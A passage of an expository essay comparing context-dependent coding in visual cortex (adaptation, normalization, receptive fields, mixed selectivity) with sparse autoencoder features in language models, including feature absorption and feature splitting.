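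Dorrell also derived conditions that the features of any optimal dictionary must meet. For two features A and B whose directions are separated by an angle θ, the most useful one is

1 − cos θ ≤ (highest activity of B while A is off) / (average activity of B over all inputs)

In other words, B must sometimes be active without A, unless their directions are nearly the same. Suppose A is "dog", B is "labrador", and "labrador" is never active while "dog" is off. The right-hand side is then zero, so the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary of this kind therefore can't keep both as separate features. It can split "dog" into separate breeds, or keep a "dog" feature that is inactive for labradors. The training objective causes absorption, so a better encoder for the same objective wouldn't remove it.

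To see whether real SAEs meet the condition, Dorrell tested one with 24,576 features, trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small. On text like its training data, none of 14 million pairs of features violated it. English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code produced some.

The violations show how a feature's relation to others can change with the data. One feature responded to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". In French text, it was active so often that some grammatical features were never active without it. In English text, one of these grammatical features was active without it in 2,115 of 2,129 cases. Another feature responded to islands and beaches in ordinary text but to nested indentation in code.

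Dorrell also applied the SAE to other layers of the model and found 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6 and none at layer 7. Layer 10 had only three, even though the SAE's reconstruction was worse there than guessing the average activation. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of how badly a dictionary fits. The test is also lenient, because a single token on which B is active without A can be enough for a pair to pass. A violation shows that the dictionary isn't optimal for the new data, but it doesn't necessarily mean that any particular label is wrong.

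Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) were more optimistic about hierarchies. Their theory, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, predicts that a large enough SAE will recover both general and specific features. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. For three hierarchies, of word beginnings, places and species, recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest sizes. Some general features became harder to find as the SAEs grew, then returned in still larger ones.

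The two theories define sparsity differently. Dorrell's objective penalises total activity, so describing a labrador with two features incurs a larger penalty than using one combined feature. The theory of Peng and colleagues limits how many features can be active at once, so a separate "dog" feature adds no penalty until that limit is reached. Whether the "dog" feature is inactive for labradors can therefore depend on how researchers define sparsity, even if the language model's representation of dogs doesn't change.

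## Can a code that shifts with context still be read?

Because of normalization, a cell can respond almost equally to a vertical bar in a textured scene and to a tilted bar by itself. Another part of the brain could use information about the background to tell the two scenes apart, but only if it changed how it interpreted the cell's response.

### Readers that adjust to context

Call anything that uses a cell's activity to estimate the stimulus a reader. It could be an experimenter with a computer or another group of neurons. With s for the stimulus, r for the response and c for the context, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each stimulus:

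P(s | r, c) = P(r | s, c) × P(s | c) / P(r | c)

An adjusting reader uses the version of P(r | s, c) that holds in the current context. A non-adjusting reader keeps using the version from the context in which it learned to interpret the cell. (A later section discusses probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's activations and can make the same mistake on new kinds of text.)

To see what errors follow, treat the four responses in the earlier example of normalization as probabilities that the cell fires during a brief glimpse. They are 0.80 for a vertical bar and 0.20 for a tilted one on a plain background, and 0.24 and 0.06 in a textured scene. If vertical and tilted bars are equally common, Bayes' rule gives these chances that the bar is vertical:

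| | Plain background | Textured scene |
|---|---|---|
| The cell fires | 80% | 80% |
| The cell stays silent | 20% | 45% |

Firing is equally good evidence of a vertical bar in both contexts, because the texture reduces the cell's firing probability by the same proportion for vertical and tilted bars. Silence is good evidence of a tilted bar on a plain background, but much weaker evidence in a textured scene, where the cell is usually silent whatever the bar's angle. A reader that learned on plain backgrounds will still assign an 80% probability to a tilted bar when the cell is silent, when the correct figure for a textured scene is 55%. Averaged over many textured scenes, it will give "vertical" a probability of 29%, although half the bars are vertical.

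A reader that doesn't adjust for context can also make the wrong choice. If 70% of bars were vertical, a silent neuron in a textured scene would still mean a 65% chance that the bar was vertical, but this reader would guess tilted.

A reader that can't identify the current context can compromise by using how common each context is. If half of all scenes are textured and the two kinds of bar are equally common, its best estimate after silence is a 36% chance that the bar is vertical. This estimate is correct on average, but too high for plain backgrounds and too low for textured ones.

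### A spike train that also carries the context

The clearest case of a code that shifts and remains readable comes from H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that fires when the scene moves horizontally in one direction. When the velocity has been varying more, H1 needs proportionally faster movement to give the same response. *Population adaptation in efficient balanced networks* describes this as a particularly striking example of an effect that also occurs in the retina, in auditory hair cells and at later sensory stages.

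Suppose H1's momentary response depends on v/σ, where v is the velocity and σ is its recent spread. This lets the cell use its full range of firing rates in both calm and turbulent flight. But the same response then corresponds to 10 degrees per second when σ is 10 and 40 degrees per second when σ is 40. A reader that learned the code in calm flight, when σ was 10, and did not adjust would underestimate velocities by a factor of four when σ rose to 40.

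Fairhall, Lewen and colleagues found in *Multiple timescales of adaptation in a neural code* that the cell's sensitivity adapts quickly, in about the time an ideal observer would need to estimate the new spread of velocities. The adaptation maximises the information the impulses carry about the changing velocity. The cell's overall firing rate takes much longer to settle.

The same group asked in *Efficiency and ambiguity in an adaptive neural code* (2001) whether information about the spread is lost. They found that it remains in the spike train, the sequence of impulses over time. The overall firing rate and statistics such as the intervals between impulses still depend on the spread after the sensitivity has adapted. A reader could therefore estimate the spread from these features and use it to convert the momentary response into a velocity. The estimate can be made nearly as fast as physically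 possible, given that the cell is noisy and any estimate of a spread requires several samples.

So the same spike train can supply both r and c in Bayes' rule. The ambiguity arises when someone reduces the response to one number, such as the firing rate at one moment.

### Which kind of reader explains human errors?

After people watch a pattern drift in one direction for a while, a pattern that moves in a slightly different direction seems to differ from the first by more than it does. After they look at a high-contrast pattern, later patterns seem fainter. Seriès, Stocker and Simoncelli (2009), in *Is the Homunculus “Aware” of Sensory Adaptation?*, asked whether an adjusting or a non-adjusting reader would make these errors. (They call the two readers "aware" and "unaware".)

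One simulation used 100 cells that preferred different directions of motion. Adaptation reduced each cell's response by up to 85%, depending on how close its preferred direction was to the adapted one. A decoder then estimated the direction of motion as the one that made the cells' responses most probable.

Three cells are enough to show why this matters. Suppose they prefer 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and a simple reader averages these directions, weighted by the cells' responses. The true direction is 30 degrees. Adapting to 0 degrees, with the reductions used in the simulation, changes the estimate as follows:

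| | Cell preferring 0° | Cell preferring 30° | Cell preferring 60° | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 50 | 100 | 50 | 30° |
| After adaptation | 7.5 | 65 | 49 | 40° |

If the reader doesn't adjust for adaptation, its estimate moves 10 degrees farther from the adapted direction. A reader that first undid each cell's reduction would still get 30 degrees.

The full simulation gave the same result for motion. The adjusting reader had no bias, while the non-adjusting one had a large bias away from the adapted direction, as people do. For contrast, Seriès and colleagues simulated 60 cells whose responses to faint patterns weakened after adaptation. Again the adjusting reader had no bias, while the non-adjusting one underestimated contrast, as people do. So a non-adjusting reader fits both biases better. But it didn't reproduce a smaller effect, the slight reversal of the direction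 bias that sometimes occurs for directions far from the adapted one. Seriès and colleagues suggest that a broadening of some cells' tuning might explain this reversal.

A biased reader may still be good at telling two similar stimuli apart. The smallest difference that it can reliably detect is

δ = D × σ̂ / (1 + b′)

where σ̂ is the spread of its estimates from trial to trial, b′ is how quickly the bias changes with the stimulus, and D depends on how reliable the detection must be. If the bias grows by half a degree for each degree of difference from the adapted direction, b′ is 0.5. The estimates are then 1.5 times as far apart as the stimuli, so the threshold falls by a third if σ̂ stays the same.

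Seriès and colleagues also derived a limit on δ, D/√I, that applies to every reader, whether or not it adjusts. Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the cells' responses change with the stimulus. An adjusting reader could remove the bias caused by misreading, but no reader can recover the precision lost when a change in context reduces I.

The evidence for non-adjusting readers is indirect, because the perceptual data came from people and the physiology from cats and monkeys. A different set of neural changes might also fit the data. An adjusting reader can also be biased if it uses few cells or combines them in a restricted way, but in these simulations those biases were small or went in the wrong direction.

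In *Sensory Adaptation within a Bayesian Framework for Perception*, Stocker and Simoncelli had offered a rival explanation in which the reader adjusts to adaptation. They assumed that adaptation makes measurements more precise near the adapted stimulus. A measurement then gives stronger evidence against values close to the adapted stimulus than against values on the far side, so the best estimate moves away from that stimulus. A stronger prior for the adapted stimulus would not explain this shift, because it would pull estimates towards the stimulus.

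### What other cells can add

Context causes no bias even in a non-adjusting reader if it changes every cell's response by the same factor. In the normalization example, add a second cell that prefers the tilted bar as strongly as the first prefers the vertical one, and let both cells have the same suppressive pool:

| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar alone | 0.80 | 0.20 |
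| Tilted bar alone | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Vertical bar in a textured scene | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The first cell can barely distinguish the last two scenes, but both cells together can tell them apart. The ratio of their responses is four to one for a vertical bar, with or without the texture, and one to four for a tilted bar. A reader that uses this ratio needs no information about the background.

Real cells don't all have the same pool, so context can change the ratios too. Ringach (2019), in *The geometry of masking in neural populations*, measured this in the primary visual cortex of five mice. The mice saw a slowly rotating grating, either alone or with a fixed vertical grating (the mask) laid over it. Ringach recorded 3,920 cells in 30 sessions or fields of view, usually about 100 at a time. The mask silenced some cells, scaled others down and left some unchanged. A few cells hardly responded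 to the rotating grating alone but responded strongly with the mask, especially when the two gratings were at right angles.

Ringach treated the activity of n cells as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each cell. As the grating rotates through every orientation, the point traces a closed loop. Adding the mask produces a second loop. The analysis uses only the direction of a point from the origin, so doubling every cell's response has no effect. One reason for this choice is that much of the variation between repeats, such as the increase when a mouse runs, changes the overall level of activity much more than its pattern.

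The mask shortened the loop by 16% on average and moved its centre by about 0.7 times its average radius. Ringach found that an affine transformation could describe the change:

r_masked(θ) ≈ A r_unmasked(θ) + t

Here r(θ) is the population's response to orientation θ, the matrix A rotates and stretches the loop, and t shifts it. Because the same A and t apply at every orientation, a reader that adjusts for context might need only one correction for a given mask, rather than a new interpretation of every response. After Ringach reduced the data to five dimensions, the distances between points on the predicted loop correlated above 0.92 with the measured distances in every experiment. But in five dimensions the transformation has 30 adjustable numbers, and Ringach fitted it separately to each experiment, so the close fit is only moderate evidence that the rule is simple.

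Decoding the masked responses as if there were no mask biased estimates of the rotating grating's orientation towards the mask's, except when the two were at right angles. Adaptation, by contrast, pushes people's estimates away from the adapted stimulus.

In principle, the population contains the information needed to correct these errors. Some cells respond strongly only when the mask is present, so their activity identifies the context. The two loops come closest where the rotating grating is also vertical, but confusing them there does little harm because the picture is a vertical grating in both cases. Ringach used only one mask orientation and didn't test a reader that first detects the mask and then adjusts. The recordings therefore show that the ambiguity is smaller for the population than for single cells, but not how well a reader could do with many possible masks.

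Orientations close to the mask's became harder to tell apart even when Ringach compared masked responses only with each other. Knowing about the mask would therefore remove the bias but wouldn't recover all the lost precision from these cells. Ringach expects a similar transformation to describe surround effects and adaptation, but this experiment tested neither.

### Brette's objection to neural codes

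The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks the dependence on context is a reason to give up the idea that neurons encode the world. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), he argued that a claim such as "this cell's spike count encodes orientation" relies on details of the experiment that the spike count doesn't carry. The experimenter knows that there is a bar, and knows its size and contrast. Without those facts, the count no longer identifies an orientation.

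In *Neural coding*, a response to 27 commentaries, Brette (2019) argued that the brain can't manipulate neural responses as a computer program manipulates symbols, because the meaning of a neural response depends on context, while a symbol means the same thing wherever the program moves it. Brette also argued that researchers often confuse what they can infer from a cell with what the animal can infer from it. For example, the cells that drive the heartbeat fire faster when an animal runs, so an experimenter could use them to estimate running speed, but few people would say the heart encodes running speed.

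In *The Bayesian brain*, a commentary that largely agrees with Brette, Rahnev wrote the cell's response as P(r | S, Θ), where S is the stimulus of interest and Θ is everything else that affects the firing, such as contrast, background, attention and arousal. A reader that doesn't know Θ has to average over all its possible values, as in the earlier example with plain and textured scenes. Twenty variables with two values each already give more than a million combinations. Rahnev considers the calculation infeasible in real brains for many kinds of response. That is a good objection to an exact calculation, but the brain might approximate it. Some variables also need no averaging, because they scale a whole population's responses up or down and barely affect their pattern.

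Several commentators defended neural codes. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, replied that one variable can encode another just by carrying statistical information about it, without being a symbol in an algorithm. On this view, a code needs no context-free meaning. Their commentary mostly defends assigning functions to individual parts of the brain, the subject of the next section, and doesn't address context dependence.

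According to Brette, the commentary by Lehky and Sereno proposed two remedies: replacing single cells with populations, and looking at the relations between population responses instead of matching each response to something outside the brain. Brette replied that only the observer notices those relations, and that a list of many firing rates raises the same problem as one. The second claim is too strong, because a list can identify a context that one number can't, as in the example with two cells. The first is harder to answer, because finding information in recorded activity doesn't show that the animal uses it. De-Wit and colleagues made a similar distinction in their commentary, arguing that what matters is what the brain could decode.

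The fly neuron is a good test of Brette's argument because he discusses adaptation directly. He claims that adaptation can increase the information available to an animal only if the animal takes account of how the code has changed. He argues that only an outside observer knows about the change, and that the animal cannot discover it because it has no independent access to the sensory signals.

Fairhall and colleagues' results count against that last step. A reader of H1 doesn't need independent access to the signals, because the spike train also carries information about the spread of velocities. But the results don't show that later neurons in the fly use this information, so they don't meet Brette's demand for evidence of compensation. Fairhall and colleagues also varied only the statistics of the movement. If another change, such as in the pattern's contrast, altered the intervals between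 spikes in the same way, a reader could mistake one context for another.

Brette also asks for a perfect match between encoding and decoding, which is more than an animal needs. A reader that doesn't adjust, and so is off by 10 degrees after adaptation, still gets useful information about direction. The human biases suggest that the brain often tolerates such errors.

To explain how the brain could read cells whose responses change with the task, Gilbert and Li proposed in 2013 that higher areas instruct V1 cells to do a particular calculation, then interpret the cells' activity as the result. A higher area would then be an adjusting reader, and would have information about the context because it had set it. Brette objects that a V1 cell may receive feedback from several areas, and that the proposal doesn't explain how they avoid sending conflicting instructions. Also, any area that receives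 V1's output without having sent the instruction would have to get information about the task from somewhere else, unless the population's activity also indicates the task.

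## What replaced the fixed feature detector?

Brette responded to context dependence by giving up the idea of a neural code. Other proposals keep more of the classical picture. In *The Embedded Neuron, the Enactive Field?* (2009), the philosophers Chirimuuta and Gold set out five of them, ordered by how much of that picture each gives up.

By then "receptive field" no longer had a single meaning. Hubel and Wiesel meant the area where small spots of light affect a cell's firing. Physiologists who enlarged a grating until the response peaked measured a "summation field", which was usually larger. Others mapped an "association field", which shows how much surrounding stimuli change a cell's response to its best stimulus. A receptive field's size also depended on recent stimulation. In the early 1990s, Gilbert, Wiesel and others put a blank patch over the receptive fields of cortical cells for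 several minutes, and the fields grew to several times their original size. They shrank back when stimuli that made the cells fire were shown again.

Some of this was already known. Stephen Kuffler, who mapped receptive fields in the cat's retina in 1953, had described the "flexibility and fluidity" of the firing patterns there. Chirimuuta and Gold don't blame Hubel and Wiesel for presenting a simpler picture, because a new science does well to look for simple rules first. They wonder whether research on visual cortex would have grown as it did without such a simple rule.

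### Stretching the receptive field

The most conservative option is to extend the concept of the receptive field to cover the new results. Chirimuuta and Gold's example is divisive normalization, which David Heeger proposed for cells in visual cortex in 1992. In his model, the cell keeps its fixed filter, and context affects only the number that divides the filter's output.

The simple version doesn't account for some results, such as surrounds that strengthen a response. Modellers can add terms for these, but with enough additions the concept might no longer be recognisable as a receptive field.

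Many scientists still treated a neuron's feature as fixed and context as a change in the strength of its response. In 2012 Carandini and Heeger described normalization as a "canonical" computation, meaning one that the brain repeats in many places. According to *Are receptive fields fixed or fluid?* (2013), researchers usually explain short-term effects of context, such as those of attention and repetition, as changes in gain, where responses get stronger or weaker but what they encode stays the same. They generally associate changes in the receptive field itself with long-term causes, such as intensive training or hearing loss. This division doesn't fit the V1 cells whose preferred contour depended on the shape a monkey was looking for.

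### Separate models, or natural images as the standard

If no single model predicts a cell's responses under all conditions, physiologists could use one model for gratings and another for films, or one for each task. Within each model, the neuron would still be a fixed filter. Chirimuuta and Gold note that this is close to normal practice, since physiologists usually fit a model to one set of data and expect it to predict other data less well.

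They still reject a collection of separate models as an ideal, because it doesn't explain why a neuron responds differently to different stimuli. If someone found the explanation, the models would presumably merge into one theory. It is also unclear which model to use for a scene that is a little like two of the categories.

Another option is to treat natural images as the standard and accept that models may not work for other stimuli. Animals evolved to see natural scenes, and these scenes seem to evoke richer responses. But in the worst case, physiologists would have to repeat forty years of experiments. They would also have to give up hoping that a full description of a cell could predict its response to any stimulus, since models fitted to natural images did worse on gratings than models fitted to gratings.

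The vision researchers who compared models in 2005 disagreed about whether to study cells with simple stimuli or natural scenes. Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon argued for simple stimuli that year in their article *In Praise of Artifice*. They reasoned that many properties of a natural scene change together, so it is hard to tell which one a cell is responding to without already having a good model of the cell.

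Natural stimuli cover many contexts, and any set of films will leave some of them out. For example, Shinji Nishimoto and Jack Gallant (2011) modelled how cells in the motion area MT respond to naturalistic films. Burnston (2016) points out in *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function* that the experimenters had added moving textured objects to the films, and that both eyes saw the same image. Many MT cells respond to differences between the two eyes' images, which are an important cue to depth. The model therefore couldn't show how these cells respond to depth, even though it was built from fairly natural stimuli.

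Lad and colleagues later combined the two approaches, using natural images to build their models and artificial pictures to test their descriptions. In 2005, supporters of simple stimuli had proposed the opposite, building models from simple stimuli and testing them on natural images.

### Explaining the circuit instead of the cell

A cell's receptive field could change with context even if the circuit around it stayed the same. The short-bar cell in the sparse coding example behaves this way, and someone who knew the network's connections could predict the cell's responses without a separate rule for each context.

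In 2005 the neuroscientist Wyeth Bair predicted that circuits and synapses would replace the receptive field as the main way to describe what V1 neurons do. The receptive field would instead be understood as emerging from the circuit and changing with the statistics of the input. Chirimuuta and Gold think this approach is promising, and that physiologists had neglected it partly because it is technically hard and partly because they were used to explaining one cell at a time.

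Modeling V1's circuits instead of individual receptive fields would mean abandoning Barlow's doctrine that single neurons are the right level for understanding the brain. It also might not work. V1 receives feedback from other areas, so its circuits could turn out to be as changeable as its receptive fields, and the model would have to include those areas too.

Neuroscientists have since taken up this option. Wu and colleagues, for example, fitted models of mouse V1 to several types of cell. But those models explain suppression by large gratings, one of the simpler effects of context.

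The most radical option on the list is to stop assuming that each part of a computational theory corresponds to a single neuron. A theory of vision could include a filter for vertical edges even if no cell behaves like one, because many cells could do the filtering together. The label "vertical" would then refer to a step in the computation those cells perform.

Fixed receptive fields gave vision modellers a set of ready-made components. Without them, modellers can be less confident that a model describes how animals see. Chirimuuta and Gold nonetheless favour somewhat loosening the connection between a model's components and cells, because researchers know so little about how neurons carry out visual computations. Requiring a cell for every component might rule out good theories too early.

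### Populations and mixed selectivity

Studying populations of neurons instead of single cells became one of the main alternatives to the feature detector. Chirimuuta and Gold mention the choice between single neurons and populations but don't list it separately. In Edge's essay collection *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski nominated "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each stand for one person or thing. He wanted researchers to think about populations instead. A year later, Rafael Yuste argued in a review, *From the Neuron Doctrine to Neural Networks*, that groups of neurons can form functional units with properties that single cells don't have.

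On a population view, neurons that are hard to label can be the most useful ones. Suppose a monkey sees picture A or picture B, and should press a lever for A in task 1 and for B in task 2. One cell fires for picture A and another fires during task 2. A downstream neuron that compares a weighted sum of their activity with a threshold can't solve this problem, whatever the weights. The sums for the two situations that call for a press always add up to the same amount as the sums for the two that don't, so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it.

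Now add a cell that fires only for picture A during task 2:

| Situation | Picture cell | Task cell | Mixed cell | Picture + task − 2 × mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, picture A (press) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Task 1, picture B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 2, picture A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 2, picture B (press) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted sum in the last column gives the right answer every time. There are 16 ways to sort the four situations into "press" and "don't press". A downstream neuron of this kind can learn 14 of them with the first two cells, and adding the mixed cell lets it learn all 16.

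The extra cell has nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that its response to a combination isn't the sum of its responses to the parts. It is useful because its response to a picture depends on the task, whereas a cell that only added the picture cell's activity to the task cell's would not help. Someone who tested the extra cell only during task 2 would call it a detector of picture A, and someone who tested it only during task 1 would find no response to either picture.

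Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks*, looked for this in recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and working memory. Monkeys had to remember a sequence of two pictures and then either recognise it or reproduce it with eye movements. The pictures were drawn from a set of four, which gave 24 combinations of sequence and task. The researchers mathematically removed each cell's selectivity for one aspect of the task, such as the identity of a picture, and could still decode that aspect from the activity of the population as a whole.

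They also measured the dimensionality of the activity, the number of independent directions in which the population's responses vary across situations. The mixed cell in the table above raises it from two to three. Higher dimensionality lets a simple downstream neuron learn more ways of sorting the situations. In the recordings, dimensionality fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This suggests the monkeys were using the mixed responses, although something else, such as a lapse of attention, could have caused both the drop and the mistakes.

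The prefrontal cortex is far from V1, and its cells may have much more mixed responses than cells that respond to edges. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat every context effect as a flaw in a cell's label. But a population account leaves the meaning of any one cell unexplained, because it describes only which situations a reader of the whole population could tell apart.

### What happened to the concept

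Neuroscientists kept using the term "receptive field" through all of this. In 2014 Adrienne Fairhall, who had worked on the fly neuron that adapts to the spread of velocities, published an essay called *The Receptive Field Is Dead. Long Live the Receptive Field?* She wrote that experiments with richer stimuli and more natural behaviour require neuroscientists to revisit their standard ideas about representation. Whether the concept survives seems to be an open question. The journal eNeuro has a topic page called *Receptive Field*, which includes an article on a faster method of mapping visual receptive fields.

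Venturelli (2021), in *Conceptual Change in Visual Neuroscience*, argues that the term "receptive field" has survived because the concept's main contribution was a "problem agenda", a connected set of questions that organised early experiments on vision and brought different fields together. Such questions might include which stimuli drive a cell and how its inputs make it respond to them. They are still worth asking even if the answer is no longer one pattern in one place. Venturelli also acknowledges that the concept has become less definite and less central. Spillmann and colleagues, by contrast, think the discovery of effects from outside the classical receptive field made the concept more important for understanding perception, because those effects resemble what people see, such as the way a surround can change a patch's apparent brightness or colour.

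### Does each part of the brain have one function?

Philosophers have had a parallel argument about what a part of the brain is for. Burnston uses "absolutism" for the view that each part should have a single function. The main test case is MT, which textbooks describe as the area for motion. Many of its cells also signal depth, some even when nothing is moving.

Burnston argues that absolutists can't fall back on a single computation that MT always carries out, whatever information it works on, because modellers haven't found one. They have several models, each of which explains some of what MT does. Very general computations, such as summation and normalization, may well occur in every area, but if so, they don't distinguish MT from the others. Nor can we predict how MT will respond to depth from knowing that it normalizes its input. Normalization is therefore of limited help in defending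 the fixed detector, since it explains how context scales a response but not what the response is about.

Other philosophers, whom Burnston calls holists, go much further and conclude that if a part's function depends on its context and on the rest of the network, there is no point in dividing the brain into parts with functions. *Getting over Atomism* (Burnston, 2019) argues that this follows only if a part must have its function more or less independently of the system around it. Burnston's alternative, "contextualism", holds that a part has real functions, but they can differ between contexts. For example, MT signals motion in some scenes and depth in others, and researchers can still say what MT and other areas each contribute within each scene.

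Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, defends more stable functions, though not absolutism. Barack distinguishes competence, what a part is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. When a monkey looks at a motionless scene, MT isn't signalling motion, but it hasn't lost the ability to. The two positions can be put side by side:

- Burnston: in moving scenes the function of MT is to signal motion, and in other scenes it may be to signal depth.
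- Barack: in every scene, MT is competent to signal motion when there is motion and depth when there is depth.

Burnston had considered a similar view and objected that an explanation of behaviour has to include what MT contributes at the time, and that an ability MT isn't using contributes nothing. Barack replies that neuroscientists also want to generalise across occasions, including those when a part fails to do what it normally does, and that they need stable competences to do so.

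A harder case for Barack is the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in motivation. Sheila Reynolds and Kent Berridge (2008) injected a drug that disrupts excitatory signals at different sites in the nucleus accumbens of rats. At many intermediate sites, the drug more often produced eating or drinking in a quiet, home-like environment, and more often produced fearful reactions in one with loud music. If competences hold in every context, then such a site seems to have the function of producing both desire and its opposite.

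Barack's solution is to include the context in the description of the function. A car's piston compresses fuel and air when the car accelerates, and in some vehicles it compresses only air to help with braking. While the car is accelerating, it is still true that the piston can compress air for braking. Similarly, a site in a rat's accumbens can produce desire when the rat is at home and dread when it is in a noisy place, and both statements are true wherever the rat is.

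Described this way, the two views are very close. Under either one, we would list what a part does in each context and predict the same firing. They differ on what counts as a change of function. For Barack, a function changes only if the part loses or gains an ability, for example because damage cuts its connections or joining one network prevents it from doing what it did in another. This distinction is useful because it separates a cell that is silent in the current scene from one that has stopped working. But almost any pattern of responses fits a stable competence if the description can include enough contexts.

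In this debate, a neuron's function also includes more than what activates it. Barack gives the example of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where the same neurons help direct both eye movements and attention. Their firing marks a location in the visual field in both cases, and the rest of the network determines whether the eyes move there. What activates a neuron and much of what it represents could therefore stay the same while its downstream effect changes.

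### A test on border ownership

Border ownership seems at first to support a single stable function. If von der Heydt is right that each cell's preferred side is fixed, a V2 cell could have the function of signalling, in every scene, that an edge belongs to something on the left. The cell can't do this when a uniform grating fills the screen, because there is no object on either side. But on Barack's view it remains competent to do so, so Burnston's list of contexts is unnecessary.

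Individual cells fit this less well, since many cells in one study signaled the opposite side when the figures changed. These reversals were too common to count as the occasional failures Barack allows for. One could treat such a cell like a site in the accumbens and say that it signals "left" for squares and "right" for overlapping outlines. Burnston could describe it in much the same way, as having two functions. Both descriptions fit the displays they were based on, but neither predicts how the cell will respond to a photograph. Chirimuuta and Gold saw this weakness in using separate models for separate stimuli.

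The idea of a stable function fits groups of cells better than single cells. With the transparent bars, for instance, the cells' average signal reversed as it should. Barack counts groups of neurons as parts of the brain, so a group could have the function even if most of its members are unreliable.

Even the group has more than one function, though, since its signal also reflects attention. Listing a separate function for each context doesn't help, because ownership and attention can affect the same cells in the same scene at the same time.

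## How far does the comparison with cortex carry over to language models?

Whether results from visual cortex apply to SAE features depends on which parts of the two systems correspond. A reasonable first attempt is:

| Visual cortex | Language model |
|---|---|
| Stimulus in the receptive field | Current token |
| Surround, recent stimuli and task | Earlier text |
| Neuron | Artificial neuron |
| Dictionary element in sparse coding | SAE feature |

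Context effects are easier to describe in a language model than in cortex. A V1 cell's response can change with the task a monkey is doing, which isn't in the image. A language model gets its instructions as text, and with fixed weights its activations depend only on the tokens so far. Every context effect therefore has some description in terms of the text, although it could be very long.

### Recording without noise

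Artificial networks are also much easier to record from. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, lists the advantages. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise. They can return to the same neurons later and find them unchanged, whereas a physiologist soon loses access to a cell. They can also read the strength of every connection, and switch any neuron off or force it on. Different teams can study the same network.

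Many disputes about cortex would be easier to settle if experiments on it could be as exact as those on a language model. Physiologists disagree about cells that respond to a mismatch partly because they can't be sure where a receptive field ends. With a language model, a researcher could put one sentence after ten thousand different openings and record each feature's exact response. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ openings just ten tokens long, and although most are nonsense, there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

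Sharing a network also doesn't guarantee that two teams study the same features, because two SAEs for the same model can differ.

### Earlier text is already in the activations

A physiologist can show a bar on a blank screen and add the surround later, but there is no exact equivalent for a language model. The model's attention layers bring information from earlier tokens into the activations at the current one, so the activations at "bank" can differ between a text about rivers and one about loans. Even a token with nothing before it isn't a neutral stimulus, because it is also the beginning of a document.

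In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how closely activations relate to earlier text by approximating the activations at each token with a weighted sum of those at earlier tokens. With 500 earlier tokens, the sum accounted for up to 80% of the variance. The exact figure is hard to interpret because a sum of so many vectors can fit much of the variance by chance. But the activations were clearly more structured than an artificial signal whose statistics stayed constant through the text.

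The SAE reads the activations only after attention has mixed in the earlier text. In the basic design, its encoder applies the same weights at every token, so the condition for feature i to be active, wᵢ · x + bᵢ > 0, is the same in every context. The texts that produce activations meeting this condition can still change, because x depends on the model's processing before the SAE.

### Evidence against neurons or against features?

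Researchers turned to SAE features because single artificial neurons had already failed as units of analysis. Bricken and colleagues presented several features of their one-layer model as units that have a specific function but don't correspond to neurons. On their view, an artificial neuron's response should often depend on context, and this dependence is not evidence against features.

The earlier example of superposition, with three features in two neurons, shows how a neuron can vary more than the features do. The first feature alone sets the first neuron to 1, and the second alone sets it to −0.5, which would look like silence in a real cell. When both are present, the neuron's value is 0.5. A physiologist recording from this neuron would say that the second feature lies in the surround and halves the response. Sparse coding, which makes the features compete, would show much less change.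 With the same penalty as before, the first feature's activity is 0.9 alone and 0.8 alongside the second.

This defence of features isn't decisive. In the sparse coding account of V1, each cell is itself a dictionary element, so it corresponds to an SAE feature rather than to an artificial neuron. Its context effects are then a more direct warning that features may also depend on context. Decoding from a whole population doesn't remove the problem. In Ringach's mice, a second grating shifted the pattern of activity across all the recorded cells, and a decoder that didn't account for the shift made systematic errors. The evidence from cortex therefore suggests what to test in a language model, but it can't replace those tests.

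### Writing the context into the dictionary

A better argument for fixed labels is that a dictionary can have a separate feature for each setting in which a concept behaves differently. It could have separate features for deception in novels, deception in business and the model's own deception, instead of a single feature for deception. Each label would stay fixed because it includes the setting. Similarly, "an edge that belongs to something on the left" describes some V2 cells better than "an edge". Researchers can also make a dictionary as large as their computing budget allows.

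Larger dictionaries tend to have more specific features, a pattern known as feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

The difficulty is that the number of combinations grows rapidly as properties are added. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three shapes in three colours. A dictionary with three colour features and three shape features can describe any of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, such as "blue square", one for each combination. Each coloured shape then activates one feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, much as it favours absorption. With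 ten properties that have three values each, a dictionary would need 30 features to represent the values separately and 59,049 to represent every combination.

Even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features, would fill up quickly if it needed a separate feature for each concept in each context. Divided evenly among just 1,000 concepts, it would have 34,000 features per concept, and fifteen yes-or-no facts about the context already give 32,768 combinations.

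A defender could reasonably reply that most combinations never occur, and that a concept needs separate features only where the setting makes a difference. But SAE training favours features that help reconstruct common activations more accurately or with fewer active features, whether or not the language model uses those activations differently. Rare settings contribute little to the loss, so they are the least likely to get their own features.

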